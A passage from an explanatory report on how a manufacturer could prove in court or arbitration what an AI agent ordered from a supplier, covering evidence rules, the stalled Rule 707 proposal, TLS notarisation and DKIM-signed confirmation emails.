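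A federal appeals court case, *United States v. Browne*, suggests how far the business records exception would reach. Prosecutors offered a set of Facebook chats as Facebook's business records. The court accepted them as business records only of which accounts had communicated and when, because Facebook did not verify or rely on what the users wrote. A pump supplier does rely on the quantity, since it has to pack and bill the order, so more of its record should qualify. The operator of a transparency log, like Facebook, does not verify or rely on the content it stores, so its business records can show when an entry arrived but not how many pumps anyone bought.

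The rules also allow a party to use a missing record as evidence. A supplier that routinely recorded every order could offer the absence of a record as evidence that no order existed. The manufacturer could answer that the signing software had failed that day, or that the supplier had a reason to leave the order out. A supplier that signs receipts only occasionally could not use this rule.

The party offering a receipt must also authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. The standard is low, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach that conclusion. Since December 2017, a party has been able to use a written certificate from a qualified person instead of live testimony, if it gives the other side notice. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process that "produces an accurate result", and Rule 902(14) covers copies that someone has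 identified digitally, for example by their hash.

Courts can still reject evidence that comes with a certificate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the older rule on showing that a process is accurate. In 12 of them, the courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. A Mississippi court refused to accept certificates as sufficient support for data from a UPS truck because they did not address the system's accuracy. A New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the certificate did nothing to establish where they came from or whether they were reliable.

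A certificate for the pump receipt should therefore cover the signature and also explain how the quantity gets from the order into the receipt, what sets the clock, and who can use the key. The manufacturer probably knows none of this about the supplier's system. It could instead call a witness who knows how the order was placed. Of the 19 opinions, 13 discussed or mentioned such testimony.

A manufacturer could also use circumstantial evidence to link the key to the supplier. In *Browne*, the defendant argued that too little evidence linked him to the account "Billy Button". The court pointed to the victims' testimony, a phone from his home and his own statement to the police that the account was his. The manufacturer could similarly show that the same key had signed 50 earlier receipts, and that the supplier had shipped and billed exactly what each one recorded.

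Vermont law presumes that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic and that its recorded time is correct, but not that its contents are true. The statute describes a blockchain as decentralised, so a transparency log with a single operator might not qualify.

Many commercial contracts send disputes to arbitration, where these rules usually don't bind the arbitrator. The manufacturer and the supplier can then settle much of a receipt's weight in advance, for example by agreeing that a signed receipt prevails over either side's internal records unless someone proves an error.

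### Would the proposed rule on AI evidence apply?

The federal judiciary has considered a new Rule 707 for evidence that AI produces. The first draft would have applied the reliability tests for expert testimony to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if that evidence would count as expert testimony when given by a person. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, objected that "machine-generated" literally describes even a computer printout. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice feared that the draft would make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data.

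The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded in May by limiting the draft to artificial intelligence. It kept the condition that the rule applies only to evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, so the rule would cover almost no receipts. An order clerk who testifies that a customer asked for 40 pumps is reporting a fact and does not need to qualify as an expert. The same should be true of a receipt for 40 pumps, even if the supplier's ordering service is an AI agent. The rule might apply to a receipt that contained an AI system's judgement, such as a finding that an order was fraudulent or that a translation met a professional standard.

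No version of Rule 707 is close to taking effect. The committee decided not to seek another round of public comment on the revised draft, and the rules the judiciary opened for comment in August 2026 included Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* records that the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. If the judiciary revives the rule, it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

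A different proposal, from Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin, would cover more receipts. He wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and have courts use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Under Bellin's approach, a supplier could no longer avoid the hearsay rule by arguing that its AI agent, not a person, made the statement. The supplier would have to show that its receipt was a business record. A manufacturer offering the receipt against the supplier would probably notice little difference, as long as courts treated the AI agent's statement as the supplier's own.

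### Why an ordinary web connection leaves no proof

Most services don't sign receipts, but nearly all use TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses. At the start of a connection, the supplier's server proves its identity with a certificate and a signature. The agent can therefore be confident that the confirmation it receives comes from the supplier, but it can't prove this to an arbitrator.

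The server's signature covers only the opening exchange, in which the two sides agree on secret keys. Both sides then use those keys to encrypt messages and to compute the codes that protect them from alteration. The agent's side can therefore write a confirmation for 40 pumps, encrypt it and attach a valid code without the supplier's help. A complete recording of the connection, with its keys, would show that the supplier's server took part but not what it sent, and a screenshot is even easier to fake.

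### Adding a notary to the connection

TLSNotary, an open-source project with support from the Ethereum Foundation, solves this by keeping the agent's side from ever holding all the keys alone during the exchange. It splits them with a third party, the notary. For the pump order, it works like this:

1. The agent's software and the notary jointly act as the client in the opening exchange with the supplier's server. Each gets only a share of the session keys, and the server sees one ordinary client.
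2. They encrypt the order together, using a technique that lets two computers calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The notary does not see the order or the access token.
3. The supplier's server returns its encrypted confirmation. The agent's side can't replace it with another, because it would need the notary's share to compute a valid code.
4. The agent's side commits itself to the contents of the exchange with hashes, and the notary signs them.
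5. Later, the manufacturer reveals the parts that matter, such as the quantity and the order number. An arbitrator checks them against the notary's signature and the supplier's certificate.

The method's great advantage over a receipt is that the supplier doesn't have to install anything or even know that a notary took part, but the joint calculation requires large uploads. In early 2025 the project estimated that a session needed about 25 megabytes of uploads, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte received. A one-kilobyte order with a two-kilobyte confirmation would take about 35 megabytes, roughly 75,000 times the size of a Sello receipt. On a connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, the upload alone would take 14 seconds. That is acceptable for a $20,000 order, but a firm whose agents take 100,000 such actions a day would have to upload 3.5 terabytes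 daily. At that time the software also supported only TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol that some servers no longer accept.

A variant that uses fewer computing resources places the notary between the agent and the supplier as a relay. The notary records the encrypted traffic, and the agent's side later proves what part of it decrypts to without revealing the rest. The arbitrator has to assume that nobody on the agent's side could interfere with the connection between the relay and the supplier. Some websites block traffic from known relays.

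In both versions, a notary that colludes with the agent's side can help it fake a confirmation. An operator that could set up a sham supplier could just as easily set up a sham notary. If the manufacturer distrusts only its operator, it can act as the notary itself and watch what its agent receives. But in a dispute with the supplier, the manufacturer would then be vouching for its own evidence, so it would need an independent notary or several notaries.

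The proof also covers only the sessions that the agent's side chooses to notarise, and the notary must take part from the start of the connection. An operator that wants to hide an order can place it without a notary. Notarising a session doesn't commit the supplier to anything new. A notarised page that says "Thank you for your order" proves that the supplier's server sent those words, but the manufacturer can use it to prove the quantity only if the page states it.

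Agent developers have started to use such proofs. In early 2025, Primus and Opacity, which develop related tools, offered plugins for ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. Both plugins could prove that a language model's reply had come from its provider, and Primus's could do the same for data from other services. Proof of a model's reply, like the model provider's own records, doesn't show what the supplier confirmed, so the agent would also have to notarise its connection to the supplier.

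### Confirmation emails as signed evidence

Many suppliers already sign their emails, although they may not think of the signatures as evidence. When a supplier emails an order confirmation, its mail server usually adds a signature under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). Receiving servers use the signature to detect forged senders. It covers selected headers, always including the sender's address, and a hash of the message body with any attachments. The public key is in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites, so anyone can look it up.

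Unlike TLS, DKIM signs emails with a private key that the recipient doesn't have. If the email states "40 pumps", the manufacturer can give the original message to an arbitrator, who can check that a server authorised by the supplier's domain signed that text. In 2016, outsiders used DKIM signatures this way to check leaked emails from the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The confirmation may also go to the address on the customer's account, and if that address belongs to the manufacturer, the operator can't discard the message.

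A domain's signature on an email has a narrower meaning than a signature on a receipt. It means that the domain takes responsibility for sending the message, so an employee with an email account could get a valid signature on a false confirmation. If the supplier uses an outside mailing company, the signature may carry that company's domain instead. A signer can also choose to sign only the first part of the body, which would let someone add text to the end without invalidating the signature.

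A bigger problem is that domain owners replace their keys and remove the old ones from the directory, so an arbitrator checking the email two years later may find no key. Some cryptographers want domain owners to publish their old private keys as well. Matthew Green urged Google to do this in 2020, so that stolen emails would no longer carry lasting proof of their origin. Once a private key is public, anyone can forge a signature with it, so an old email is good evidence only if someone can show that its signature existed before the key was published.

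A manufacturer that relies on confirmation emails should save the complete original message, because a printout or forwarded copy usually loses the email's digital signature. It should look up the key that verifies the signature the same day, and have a timestamp authority sign both the message and the key record. When a supplier sends emails but doesn't sign receipts, these steps cost almost nothing.

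| Evidence | Who signs | What the supplier has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty-signed receipt | The supplier | Install signing software and protect a key | Few suppliers offer one |
| AS2 receipt | The supplier's messaging server | Set up a connection with each customer | Covers arrival, not acceptance |
| Qualified registered delivery | The delivery service | Accept messages through the service | Covers delivery only |
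| TLS notarisation | The notary | Nothing | The notary may collude, and each session is costly |
| DKIM | The sending domain's mail server | Send a confirmation by email | Old keys disappear |

If none of these exists, the manufacturer can use records kept by others, such as the carrier and the bank. In a lawsuit, it can also ask the court to make the supplier produce its order database and server logs. The supplier will have controlled those records since the day of the order, so the manufacturer should send it a written demand to preserve them as soon as the wrong number of pumps arrives.
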